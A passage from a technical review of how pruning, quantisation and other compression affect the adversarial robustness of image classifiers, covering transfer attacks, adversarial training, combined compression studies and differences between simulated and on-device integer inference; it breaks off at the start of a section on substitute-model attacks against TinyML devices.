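Even rounding to 16 bits, which is extremely fine, defeated many of the DeepFool inputs. The Boundary Attack and AutoAttack changed the image by similar amounts, but only AutoAttack transferred well. The Boundary Attack, like DeepFool, produces inputs close to the decision boundary. The L∞ version of C&W also looks for a small change, but it limits the largest change to any one value, and its total change was over four times that of the Euclidean version.

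At 8 bits, rounding the input image probably contributes to the failure. With 256 levels between 0 and 1, half a step is about 0.002. DeepFool's average change was only half that, so rounding may have removed much of it. *TREND* (2020) likewise found very little transfer to networks that round their inputs coarsely.

Costa and Pinto also attribute failed transfer to misaligned gradients. They report a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the gradients of the original CIFAR-10 network and those of its 16-bit version, but 0.99 for a network that recognises diseases of coffee plants. The 0.00 is probably a measurement error. The two CIFAR-10 networks had almost the same clean accuracy, their accuracy under transferred PGD attacks fell along the same curve, and AutoAttack worked nearly as well on one as on the other. Attacks that follow the gradient would be unlikely to affect both networks so similarly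 if their gradients were perpendicular.

Other evidence on quantised targets is mixed. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) found that attacks computed on full-precision networks disturbed the inner layers of quantised networks much less than attacks computed directly on the quantised networks. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) found that attacks computed on an imitation of a device's network transferred equally well to 8-bit hardware and to full-precision networks.

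### Networks trained separately

Transfer is much weaker when the compressed network does not start from the trained original. In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) trained a full-precision network and separate 1- to 4-bit versions on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. FGSM and iterative FGSM attacks transferred poorly between these networks, and the cosine similarity between their gradients was close to zero.

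They attribute this partly to rounding and partly to the misaligned gradients. Separate training could explain the misalignment at least as well as quantisation. In Rehman and Shafique's study, the quantisation-aware networks started from the trained original, and their gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original's. Those networks also used 8 bits, however, so comparing the two studies does not show whether separate training or quantisation caused the misalignment. Training a second full-precision network from a new seed would have shown how much came from quantisation.

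Bernhard and colleagues used the weak transfer as a defence. Their system runs the original network and four quantised versions, and on CIFAR-10 it answers only if at least four of the five agree. It answered for 87 percent of normal images and was right on 90 percent of those. It rejected or correctly classified 60 percent of the adversarial images computed on the original with C&W, but only 44 percent of those computed with iterative FGSM. The device would also have to store and run all five networks, including the uncompressed one, so compression would save neither memory nor computation. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements it.

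### One pattern for many images

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a network misclassify many images. It is a more practical threat to a camera than an attack tailored to each picture, because the attacker can compute the pattern in advance. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) tested such patterns on compressed versions of a ResNet-18, changing each pixel by at most 10 grey levels out of 255.

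One study compared two ways of pruning. Post-training pruning removed the least active 30 percent of one block of layers from the trained original, then fine-tuned the result. Adversarial patterns computed on these networks harmed the original as much as patterns computed on the original itself. In soft filter pruning, the training program repeatedly sets the weakest filters to zero while the network is still learning. Patterns computed on these networks were only about half as harmful to the original.

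Soft filter pruning removed only 10 percent of the filters in each layer, so the amount of pruning cannot explain the difference. The more likely reason is that the network learned different features during its own training. Lower clean accuracy could also explain the difference on CIFAR-10, where the soft-pruned network was 79.5 percent accurate and the original 94.0 percent. But on SVHN the two networks' clean accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other, and the soft-pruned network still resisted patterns from other networks better.

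The CIFAR-10 networks quantised to 2 to 4 bits showed a sign of gradient masking. Patterns computed directly on them caused error rates of about 54 to 63 percent, while patterns transferred from the original or post-training-pruned networks caused at least 67 percent. Transferred patterns should not have been stronger than those computed on the attacked network itself. The SVHN networks did not show this sign.

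Matachana and colleagues suggest that a company could compress the same base network in different ways for different devices, so that no single pattern fools them all. This would make a mass attack harder, but their own results show that ordinary post-training pruning would not make the networks different enough. An attacker who buys one device of each kind could still compute a pattern for each.

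### Pruning chosen to resist transfer

Ordinary pruning may leave attacks intact because it removes the wrong weights for that purpose. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RaPA*, computed attacks on a ResNet50 that pushed images towards a chosen wrong class. For each adversarial image, they then estimated how much the attack relied on each weight:

I(θ_i) = (∂²L/∂θ_i²) · θ_i²

Small weights usually score low because the score includes the factor θ_i². Removing the lowest-scoring 0.5 percent of weights changed almost nothing, but removing the highest-scoring 0.5 percent cut the success rate of seven existing attack methods from about 98 percent to between 16 and 51 percent. Part of this drop may reflect damage to the whole network, because Su and colleagues also note that removing the most important weights quickly degrades it.

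O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022), in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, had already designed a pruning rule with a similar aim. It gives each weight the score

s(θ_n) = − Σ ∂L(θ, x_adv, y)/∂θ_n

where the sum runs over adversarial versions of the training images, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. These are the weights whose increase would most raise the loss on adversarial inputs. The pruned network then gets 40 rounds of fine-tuning.

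They tested the rule on four kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier, shrinking each by factors of 2 to 32. When they applied the rule across the whole network, PGD inputs computed on the original mostly failed on the pruned version, and accuracy on them was never far below clean accuracy. PGD attacks computed on the pruned networks themselves still succeeded, so pruning had changed which inputs were adversarial without eliminating them. Adding 8-bit quantisation barely changed the transfer results.

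The rule probably does not work for the intended reason, because it ignores the sign of a weight. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about −θ_n · ∂L/∂θ_n, which depends on that sign. If the derivative is 2, deleting a weight of 0.3 lowers the loss by about 0.6, but deleting a weight of −0.3 raises it by the same amount.

A simpler explanation is that the rule removes many large weights, and fine-tuning then produces a rather different network. Randomly pruned networks also resisted transferred attacks well at low compression, even though random pruning ignores adversarial inputs, but they lost accuracy faster as compression increased. The transfer tests used adversarial versions of training images, so they do not show how well the resistance extends to new images.

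### Inputs on which the two networks disagree

A network and its compressed copy can classify the same image differently even without an attacker. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) compared ImageNet classifiers with their 8-bit versions on ordinary images. The last column of the table shows the share of images that exactly one of the two versions classified correctly.

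| Network | Original accuracy (%) | 8-bit accuracy (%) | Only original correct (images) | Only 8-bit correct (images) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1 |
| MobileNet | 69.1 | 67.4 | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9 |

ResNet50's accuracy fell by only two points because new correct answers offset most of the new errors. About four times as many images switched between correct and incorrect as the fall in accuracy suggests. This count excludes images that the original and compressed networks both misclassify, but in different ways.

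Differential testing looks for such disagreements. The method comes from software engineering, where a tester runs two programs that should do the same job on the same input and compares the results. *DiffGAN* (2024) lists several uses for it with neural networks, including choosing between networks of similar accuracy, checking an updated network against its predecessor, and finding where a compressed network differs from its original.

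*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) defines a deviated behaviour as any prediction by the compressed network that differs from the original's, and a triggering input as an input that causes one. Its tool, DFLARE, starts from images that both networks classify the same way and searches for altered versions that they classify differently. In one example, a quantised digit classifier labelled two altered digits as a 9 and a 6, but the original network gave them other labels. DFLARE is meant to find such cases before release, since the images used during compression may not reveal them.

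A triggering input is not necessarily adversarial, because the compressed network may be the one that is right, or the altered image may differ from the normal one by more than an attacker is allowed to change it. But an attacker can make an input that fools only the compressed copy. If the alarm company investigates a missed intruder by running the footage only through the network on its server, it may find nothing wrong, so it also needs to run the footage through the exact version in the camera.

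## Several compression steps at once, with and without adversarial training

The alarm company will probably use more than one compression step. It might prune its network, fine-tune it and then round it to 8 bits. Most of the experiments so far measured one step at a time, and nobody can predict the combined effect by adding up the separate effects.

One reason is that a prediction changes only when the margin reaches zero. Suppose that pruning lowers the correct class's margin on an image by 0.3, and that rounding does the same. If the margin was 0.5, the network still classifies the image correctly after either step alone, but not after both. If the margin was 0.2, either step alone causes an error, and adding the other makes no difference. Images of the first kind make the combined loss of accuracy larger than the sum of the separate losses, and images of the second kind make it smaller.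 An attack also reduces the margin, so two steps that are harmless together on normal images may cause errors under attack.

The steps also affect each other directly, because each one works on the weights that the previous one left behind.

### Why the order matters

If the engineer prunes first and then rounds the weights to a grid that includes zero, the pruned weights stay at zero. A binary network cannot represent a zero weight, so binarising a pruned network makes every pruned weight nonzero again unless the device also stores the pruning mask.

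Quantising a network before pruning it can cause the wrong weights to be removed. With a quantisation step of 0.25, for example, the weights 0.30 and 0.36 both round to 0.25, so magnitude pruning may delete the one that was originally larger.

Sharing values can undo pruning too. If a clustering algorithm puts the weights 0, 0.04 and 0.08 in one cluster, all three take the value 0.04 and the pruned connection returns. *Deep Compression* avoids this by clustering only the surviving weights. Hashing makes the problem worse because each random group is likely to contain both pruned and surviving connections. A mask marking the pruned connections solves this but needs extra storage. At 1/64 compression, a hashed layer stores half a bit per connection, so an uncompressed mask of one bit per connection would triple its size. Even if only a tenth of the connections survive, the best possible encoding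 of a random mask takes about 0.47 bits per connection, nearly as much as the shared values.

Fine-tuning between steps changes the surviving weights again, so the next step needs a different grid or different clusters than the original network would have needed.

The effect of order depends on how severe each step is. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, propose applying the weaker step first and the stronger one last, where the stronger step is the one that lowers performance more on its own. They prove a version of this for pruning and quantisation, assuming that errors in different layers do not affect each other and that performance falls in proportion to the total squared error. In one test they removed 5 percent of a language model's weights and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The order made almost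 no difference with 8-bit quantisation. But with 4-bit quantisation, which does far more damage than such light pruning, quantising first gave a perplexity about 50 points higher than pruning first.

*Semantic Retention and Extreme Compression in LLMs* (2025) argues instead that the order of the compression steps mainly changes how the errors are distributed, not how much information the model loses. Both claims can be true, since a model may tolerate an error in one place much better than in another.

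Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in two image classifiers and in a language model that combined pruning with shared weights, but they measured only performance on normal inputs. Robustness often falls before clean accuracy does, so the best order for clean accuracy may not be the best for robustness.

### Combined compression and corrupted images

Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (December 2025) tested far more combinations in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*. They applied pruning, 8-bit quantisation and weight clustering to ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, separately and together. They pruned half the weights and used 16 clusters. This gave 16 versions of each network, including the original.

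They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with 15 natural corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and snow, at five levels of severity. For each corruption c, they divided the compressed network's errors by the original's:

CE_c = Σ_s E_s,c(compressed) / Σ_s E_s,c(original)

where s is the severity and E is the error rate. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. A value of 90 means about 10 percent fewer errors than the original network.

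The table shows averages over the three networks. The "expected" columns are calculated by adding the separate changes from 100.

| Compression | CIFAR-10 | Expected | CIFAR-100 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, after training | 105.5 | – | 109.0 | – |
| Pruning | 88.0 | – | 98.0 | – |
| Clustering | 89.6 | – | 96.5 | – |
| Pruning and 8-bit | 94.0 | 93.5 | 105.4 | 107.0 |
| Clustering and 8-bit | 94.4 | 95.1 | 103.6 | 105.5 |
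| Pruning and clustering | 88.9 | 77.6 | 97.1 | 94.5 |
| All three | 92.1 | 83.1 | 102.6 | 103.5 |
| 8-bit, quantisation-aware | 141.8 | – | 117.2 | – |
| Pruning and 8-bit, quantisation-aware | 88.8 | 129.8 | 97.3 | 115.2 |

Pruning and rounding after training had almost additive effects. In contrast, pruning and clustering each reduced errors on CIFAR-10 by more than 10 percent, but together they did no better than pruning alone. Extra training is a likely reason, because both methods include fine-tuning and both raised average clean accuracy, from 85.2 percent to 88.2 with pruning and 87.6 with clustering. If the original networks had not trained for long enough, either method would fix that, and the second would have little left to improve. Da Silva and colleagues do not report what the same extra training does without compression.

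The largest interaction is probably the result of a technical failure. Before conversion to 8-bit integers, the networks with quantisation-aware training had a mean corruption error of 88.1 on CIFAR-10 and a clean accuracy of 88.3 percent. Conversion raised the error to 141.8 and lowered the accuracy to 73.5 percent. ResNet-50 was affected most, with a corruption error of 201.7. When the networks were also pruned, conversion changed almost nothing. Pruning may somehow have protected them, but a faulty conversion of the unpruned networks seems more likely, since 8-bit rounding rarely lowers clean accuracy by 15 points.

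ResNet-50 compressed with all three methods had the lowest corruption error on CIFAR-10, 76.7, and was about one-eighth the size of the original. This is only weak evidence about attacks, because fog and noise are not chosen to make the network fail. Da Silva and colleagues cite *RobustMQ*, a 2023 benchmark in which networks quantised to fewer bits were more robust to attacks but less robust to natural corruptions.

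### Combined compression under attack

Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik (2025) ran the closest equivalent experiment that includes attacks in *The Effects of Compounded Model Size Reductions on Adversarial Robustness*. They applied quantisation, pruning and clustering alone and in combination, and tested the networks with FGSM and PGD after adversarial training. Compression generally lowered robustness, but combining methods did no more harm than using one, which suggests that the methods' effects overlap rather than add up.

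Clustering is different from hashing, and no published study appears to have attacked a network compressed with pruning, quantisation and hashing together. Most attack experiments cover pairs of methods, especially pruning with quantisation, and a few cover three methods but not hashing. One of the pairs, greedy adversarial pruning followed by 8-bit rounding, was meant mainly to stop transfer attacks.

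Most of the other evidence on pairs of compression steps comes from networks with adversarial training. Such training makes compression harder in one respect, because the network has to correctly classify every image within the perturbation budget around each training image. This requires a more complicated boundary between classes, and pruning leaves fewer weights to form it.

### Compression as a constraint on adversarial training

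The simplest approach is to train adversarially, compress, and fine-tune adversarially. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, instead made compression part of the training problem. Their method, ATMC, combines pruning, quantisation and factorisation, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of matrices that take less storage. Each layer's weights have the form

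W = UV + C

where C corrects what the product UV gets wrong. The matrices are not necessarily small, but most of their entries must be zero. With θ for all the entries of U, V and C in every layer, the problem is

minimise over θ: Σ_(x,y) max L(θ, x′, y), where ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

subject to: Σ_l ( ‖U_l‖₀ + ‖V_l‖₀ + ‖C_l‖₀ ) ≤ k

and |U_l|₀ ≤ 2^b, |V_l|₀ ≤ 2^b, |C_l|₀ ≤ 2^b for every layer l

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimum, the engineer looks for weights that keep even this loss low. ‖ ‖₀ counts non-zero entries, while | |₀ counts distinct non-zero values. For example, the list 0.5, 0, −0.25, 0.5 has three non-zero entries but only two distinct non-zero values. So k limits how many weights the network keeps, and b limits how many bits each one needs.

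The two limits are difficult to enforce together but easy to enforce separately. Gui and colleagues therefore keep two copies of the weights, a sparse one and a quantised one, and gradually pull them together. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Use PGD to compute adversarial versions of the training images.
2. Adjust the sparse copy to lower the loss on those images and to move closer to the quantised copy. Keep its k largest entries and set the rest to zero.
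3. Cluster the weights to update the quantised copy, with one cluster fixed at zero.
4. Add the remaining difference between the copies to a running total, which strengthens the pull in the next round.

The fixed zero cluster prevents the clustering step from bringing pruned weights back.

The table shows results for a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of 8/255 in both training and testing. "Sequential" means adversarial training, then pruning, then adversarial fine-tuning. "Joint pruning" enforces the limit k during adversarial training but uses neither factorisation nor quantisation. All accuracies are in percent.

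| Method | Clean, 0.5% of weights kept | PGD, 0.5% kept | Clean, 0.1% kept | PGD, 0.1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72.96 | 45.69 | 55.10 | 33.98 |
| Joint pruning | 75.63 | 48.13 | 55.64 | 35.32 |
| ATMC, 32-bit | 75.69 | 48.75 | 56.78 | 36.08 |
| ATMC, 8-bit | 74.86 | 48.10 | 55.88 | 35.29 |

With 0.5 percent of the weights left, ATMC was 3.06 points more robust than the sequential method. Joint pruning accounts for 2.44 of those points, so factorisation added little. Factorisation mattered more in a ResNet101 with 0.08 percent of its weights left. Under the default budget of 4/255, that network's robust accuracy was 32.54 percent with the sequential method, 40.24 percent with joint pruning and 43.47 percent with ATMC.

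ATMC lost 0.65 points of robust accuracy in going from 32 to 8 bits at the milder pruning level and 0.79 at the harsher one, so pruning and quantisation barely interacted. This may depend on learning the quantisation grid during training. On SVHN, Gui and colleagues compared 8-bit ATMC with a version trained at 32 bits and then rounded to an evenly spaced grid. The rounded version was 1.0 point less robust with 1 percent of the weights kept and 5.0 points less robust with 0.1 percent. The two versions differ in grid spacing as well as in when they were quantised, so the test does not show which difference caused the loss.

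ATMC's reported model sizes are too small because Gui and colleagues count the bits for each remaining weight and the list of shared values, but not the positions of those weights. If one weight in a thousand remains, at random positions, recording each position takes at least 11 bits on average, more than the 8 bits for the weight itself. The reported robust accuracies may also be somewhat too high, because the PGD attack used only seven steps.

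### Before, during or after adversarial training

In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 methods that prune networks while trying to preserve robustness, and sorted them by when pruning takes place.

| Pruning | Usual procedure | Number of methods |
|---|---|---|
| After training | Train adversarially, prune, fine-tune adversarially | 15 |
| Before training | Use a short training run to find a mask, reset the remaining weights, train adversarially | 6 |
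| During training | Remove and restore weights throughout one adversarial training run | 5 |

All three approaches try to find the best mask m for weights θ:

minimise over m: Σ_(x,y) max L(θ ⊙ m, x + δ, y), with at most k ones in m

There are too many possible masks to try them all. Even a small layer of 100 weights, with 50 to keep, has about 10²⁹. The methods differ mainly in how they approximate the best mask.

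In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye and colleagues (2019) start from an adversarially trained network, continue adversarial training with a penalty that gradually pushes the weights towards a sparse pattern, and then prune the smallest weights. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Ye and colleagues found that a large network pruned to a given size could be both accurate and robust, while a network of that size trained adversarially from scratch could lose both. Pruning individual weights worked best and pruning whole filters worst.

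HYDRA (Sehwag and colleagues, 2020) also prunes after training, but it gives each weight an importance score instead of relying on the weight's size. It adjusts the scores to lower the loss on adversarial inputs and removes the weights with the lowest scores, so a small weight can be kept if robustness depends on it. HYDRA's networks were more accurate and more robust than those of Ye and colleagues, but less so than unpruned networks. A newer method, S2AP (2025), looks for scores around which the loss is flat, so that small changes in the scores raise the loss less.

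Pruning before training builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains a small one that can learn equally well by itself. Studies disagree on whether this holds for robust networks. Ye and colleagues could not get both accuracy and robustness by training a small network from the original network's starting weights, but Liao and colleagues could. Ye's group removed whole filters, whereas Liao's removed individual weights over several rounds, so the type of pruning may explain the disagreement.

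Published accuracies do not show which timing is best, because the methods were tested with different networks, training procedures and attacks. Piras and colleagues found that at most ten of the 26 methods had been tested with AutoAttack, though some predate it. Three had been tested using PGD with fewer than ten steps. None had a full published curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget, and only HYDRA had been tested at even a few budgets. Their survey therefore includes a common benchmark that uses AutoAttack and a second attack, which searches for the smallest successful change to each image and so gives the whole curve in one run.

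Even with adversarial training, the effect of pruning remains disputed. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes the findings as contradictory and names the training method as one reason. It also cites evidence that adversarially trained networks are more sensitive to changes in their weights than ordinary ones. Rounding weights to 8 bits does little harm to robust networks in practice, even though it changes every weight slightly.

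### Adversarial fine-tuning after compression

Adversarial training is slow because every training step includes an attack. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tested a faster alternative. They trained a network normally, compressed it, then trained it on adversarial inputs for only three passes through the data. On CIFAR-10 this fine-tuning took about 10 minutes, compared with 118 minutes for adversarial training of the full network.

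The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The uncompressed network reached about 57 percent after adversarial training.

| Training before compression | Compression | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Filters pruned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 56.99 |
| Ordinary | 8-bit | 0.09 | 0.01 | 60.03 |
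| Adversarial | Filters pruned | 35.31 | 3.26 | 57.13 |
| Adversarial | 8-bit | 58.08 | 3.98 | 57.23 |

Rounding an adversarially trained network to 8 bits left its robustness intact, but fine-tuning it on normal images then removed nearly all of that robustness (see the column for ordinary fine-tuning). Fine-tuning also raised clean accuracy from 85.64 to 90.75 percent, so a test on clean images alone would have missed the loss.

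The last column suggests that adversarial fine-tuning can replace full adversarial training, but the comparison favours fine-tuning because the full training lasted only 20 passes. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, a large WideResNet trained this way had a robust accuracy of 3.09 percent under AutoAttack, and Thorsteinsson and colleagues acknowledge that its training was not optimal. A pruned and adversarially fine-tuned version had a robust accuracy of 11.88 percent, but its clean accuracy was 38.57 percent instead of 55.11.

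Robust accuracy was also much lower in the AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained WideResNet had 19.99 percent and the fine-tuned 8-bit version 20.77. The appendix to the same paper gives 15.89 and 17.09 for what should be the same experiment. The fine-tuned version is slightly more robust in both, but the exact values are unreliable. The earlier 57 percent was for a ResNet-18, a different network, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the stronger attack.

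Barsbey and colleagues pruned whole structures from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and then fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning, even when adversarial, made robustness fall much faster relative to clean accuracy as they pruned more. This need not contradict the full recovery in the table, since a network that recovers at one level of pruning may not recover at a higher one. An engineer should measure robust accuracy again after every round of fine-tuning.

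Thorsteinsson and colleagues never pruned and quantised the same network, so their study does not show whether the two effects add up.

### ARMOR: pruning and 8-bit rounding on radar images

*ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. Its system compresses classifiers for synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The system could run on a small satellite, where memory and power are scarce.

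ARMOR first trains the network adversarially. It then removes one channel, a filter together with its output, at a time. The next channel to go is the one with the highest priority:

priority = hardware cost saved / importance of the channel

The program can measure hardware use as computation, delay or chip resources. It scores a channel's importance by the size of its weights or activations, or by an estimate of how much the loss would change without the channel. Unlike HYDRA's scores, these scores do not measure the loss on adversarial inputs. Instead, the program runs PGD after every removal and stops pruning once robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5 percent of its starting value. Ten passes of adversarial fine-tuning follow, and then 8-bit rounding without further training.

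Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested three networks on two radar image datasets, MSTAR (ground vehicles) and FUSAR-Ship (ships). They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, using neither compression step, each alone, and both together. The table shows the points of robust accuracy lost compared with the uncompressed network, so negative values are gains. The interaction is the loss from both steps together minus the sum of the losses from each step alone.

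| Network and dataset | 8-bit | Pruned | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, MSTAR | 0.38 | 1.65 | 1.94 | −0.09 |
| AlexNet, MSTAR | 0.70 | 1.48 | 2.31 | +0.13 |
| Two-Stream, MSTAR | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.32 | +0.42 |
| Attn-CNN, FUSAR-Ship | −0.30 | 2.54 | 1.62 | −0.62 |
| AlexNet, FUSAR-Ship | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Two-Stream, FUSAR-Ship | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.15 |

The effects are almost exactly additive. The largest interaction, −0.62 points, amounts to about 25 of the 4,006 ship images, and the signs of the interactions show no consistent pattern. On MSTAR, AlexNet became 18 times smaller, its robust accuracy fell from 75.42 to 73.11 percent, and its clean accuracy stayed at about 92 percent.

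This is good evidence that an engineer can prune a robust network moderately and then round it to 8 bits without a hidden extra loss of robustness. The evidence does not extend to harsher compression, because ARMOR stops pruning before robustness falls far and 8-bit rounding is mild, which left little room for either step to worsen the effect of the other. The results of Kim and Gui suggest that order and timing matter much more at 4 bits or with 0.1 percent of the weights left.

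A further limitation is that the published attack settings do not specify how PGD computes gradients through the rounded activations of the 8-bit networks. Masked gradients could make PGD underestimate how much robustness is lost to rounding. A test with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, would help to rule this out.

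## From simulated compression to real devices

Researchers simulated many of the quantised networks in these experiments in 32-bit floating point instead of running them in integer arithmetic. Rehman and Shafique did this for most of their tests. Such a simulation reproduces the rounding and clipping, but as *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes, it does not show how fast a network runs on the chip. A simulation and a device can also classify the same image differently.

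### Integer arithmetic

An integer device multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit inputs and adds up the products in a 32-bit total, a. It then rescales the total to 8 bits for the next layer. In the simplest case, with Δ_w, Δ_x and Δ_out for the step sizes of the weights, inputs and outputs, this gives

q_out = clip(round(M · a), −128, 127), where M = Δ_w · Δ_x / Δ_out

The total is normally exact, but software libraries rescale it in slightly different ways. Suppose the total a is 1,249 and the multiplier M is 0.01. One library calculates 12.49 and rounds it to 12. Another stores M as 0.01001, calculates 12.50 and rounds it to 13. The next layer's input therefore differs by a full step between the two libraries.

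In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) measured how often such differences change a network's prediction. Shin ran the same 8-bit ResNet-50, with the same step sizes, on several processors and compared their predictions for 1,000 images. Two ARM processors that used the same integer kernel, the routine that multiplies and rescales, gave the same prediction for every image. Pairs with different kernels matched on 958 to 965 images. At 32 bits, every pair matched on all 1,000. A standard accuracy test would have missed most of the disagreements, because new errors and new correct answers largely cancelled out.

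Shin also tried restricting the step sizes to powers of two, so that every processor could rescale by shifting bits. This had worked for two kernels on a single graphics processor. Between an Intel processor and a Raspberry Pi, however, the coarser grid made the differences larger, and agreement fell from 958 images to 919 or 869, depending on how Shin rounded the step sizes.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, report much better agreement. They ran two 8-bit ImageNet classifiers on two generations of Raspberry Pi, whose processors use different multiplication instructions. Each classifier's outputs were identical to the last bit on both devices for all 500 images. They attribute disagreements on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, to an instruction that adds pairs of products in 16 bits. Two products of 255 × 127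 add up to 64,770, but a signed 16-bit number cannot exceed 32,767, so the processor clips the sum.

That cannot be the only cause, because Shin also found that two ARM processors gave different results. The two studies used different networks and mostly different software, and the library in the Raspberry Pi test evidently rescaled in the same way on both processors. So the alarm company cannot tell from the chip family alone whether two cameras will give the same results.

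Floating-point results vary between chips too, though usually by much less. The order in which a chip adds numbers affects the rounding. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the exact answer is 1, but one Nvidia graphics processor returned 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905. A difference this small changes a prediction only if the image lies extremely close to the boundary between two classes.

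### Fusion and fallback

Devices often fuse several operations into one to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. Fusing can change where rounding takes place. Suppose a network adds 0.3 and 0.4 on a grid with steps of 0.5. If it rounds both numbers first, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. A fused operation that rounds only the sum, 0.7, gives 0.5. According to *DPVO-QAT++* (2025), simulations usually do the opposite and split a single rounding step into four separate operations on a graphics processor, which can make the simulated network slower than the original.

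Not every operation runs in 8 bits, either. *Transformer Redesign for Late Fusion of Audio-Text Features on Ultra-Low-Power Edge Hardware* (2025) describes how the compiler for Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip, leaves unsupported operations to the main processor. *Closing the Null Space* (2026) found 32-bit operations inside a nominally 8-bit image generator. In one of Shin's tests, the compiler put the first part of an object detector on the AI chip in 8 bits and left most of the rest on the main processor in 32 bits. A simulation that rounded every layer would include rounding that this device does not do, so it might show gradient masking that is absent on the device.

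Such changes can happen without warning. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's software accepted a setting for one set of kernels but used another. One of Qualcomm's AI chips did not use the step sizes that Shin supplied, and accuracy fell from 75 to 0.5 percent without an error message.

Simulation also makes very low precision look more practical than it is. In *Why Sub-4-Bit Vision CNNs Collapse and Where Mixed-Precision Recovery Stops* (2026), an 8-bit image classifier took 6.65 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, while a 3-bit version took 376.8 milliseconds because the processor had to unpack the weights before using them. Some specialised chips handle low precision well, but on ordinary hardware an engineer would probably choose 8 bits. The large apparent gains in robustness at 1 to 3 bits therefore matter less than they might seem to.

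A good simulation can still estimate average robustness well, as Rehman and Shafique's check on a Jetson board showed. It is less reliable for a single adversarial input close to the decision boundary, where one rounding step may change the predicted class.

### Integer networks without a usable gradient

Costa and Pinto tested networks in the format of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a library for microcontrollers. This format lets the inputs, weights and outputs of a single layer each have the binary point in a different place. The attack software could not compute gradients through these integer operations, and the exact gradient would have been zero almost everywhere anyway. Costa and Pinto therefore ran their gradient attacks on the original 32-bit networks and used the resulting adversarial inputs against the integer versions.

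This is a limitation of the software more than an obstacle to a determined attacker. An attacker who has extracted the weights and step sizes can rebuild the network as a simulation and use the straight-through estimator to approximate gradients. The simulation can give a useful attack direction even if it does not match the device on every image.

An attacker who can only query the device might estimate the gradient from small changes in its output:

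∂F/∂x_i ≈ ( F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

Here F is an output score, h is a small number, and e_i is a change to pixel i alone. If h is too small to move the pixel to another grid value, both scores are equal and the estimate is zero. Costa and Pinto found that 88 percent of the estimated gradient entries were zero for their 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, but so were 70 percent for the original network, which suggests that the estimation method caused some of the zeros.

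The ZOO attack, which relies on such estimates, did not lower the 8-bit network's accuracy from 87.5 percent when run directly on it, but ZOO inputs computed on the original network reduced it to 39.6 percent. Square Attack, a random search, had the same problem even though it uses no gradients. It left 82.3 percent accuracy when run directly on the 8-bit network and 29.9 percent when transferred from the original. One likely reason is that an 8-bit output can record probabilities only in steps of about 0.004, so the output often does not show whether a change has helped.

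These figures undermine Costa and Pinto's conclusion that quantisation moves images further from the decision boundary. They base it partly on the Boundary Attack, which changed images by an average Euclidean distance of 1.38 to fool the 8-bit network, compared with 0.19 for the original. But AutoAttack inputs computed on the original network reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8 percent with an average change of 0.17 before rounding. The Boundary Attack therefore missed much smaller changes that would have fooled the 8-bit network.

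### A substitute learned from 50,000 queries

*Breaking TinyML*, from June 2026, works around the missing gradient by attacking a substitute network. The attacker can see only the class the device assigns to each image, not its weights, gradients or probabilities. The researchers recorded the device's outputs for 50,000 images, trained a larger full-precision network to reproduce them, and computed FGSM and PGD attacks on that network.

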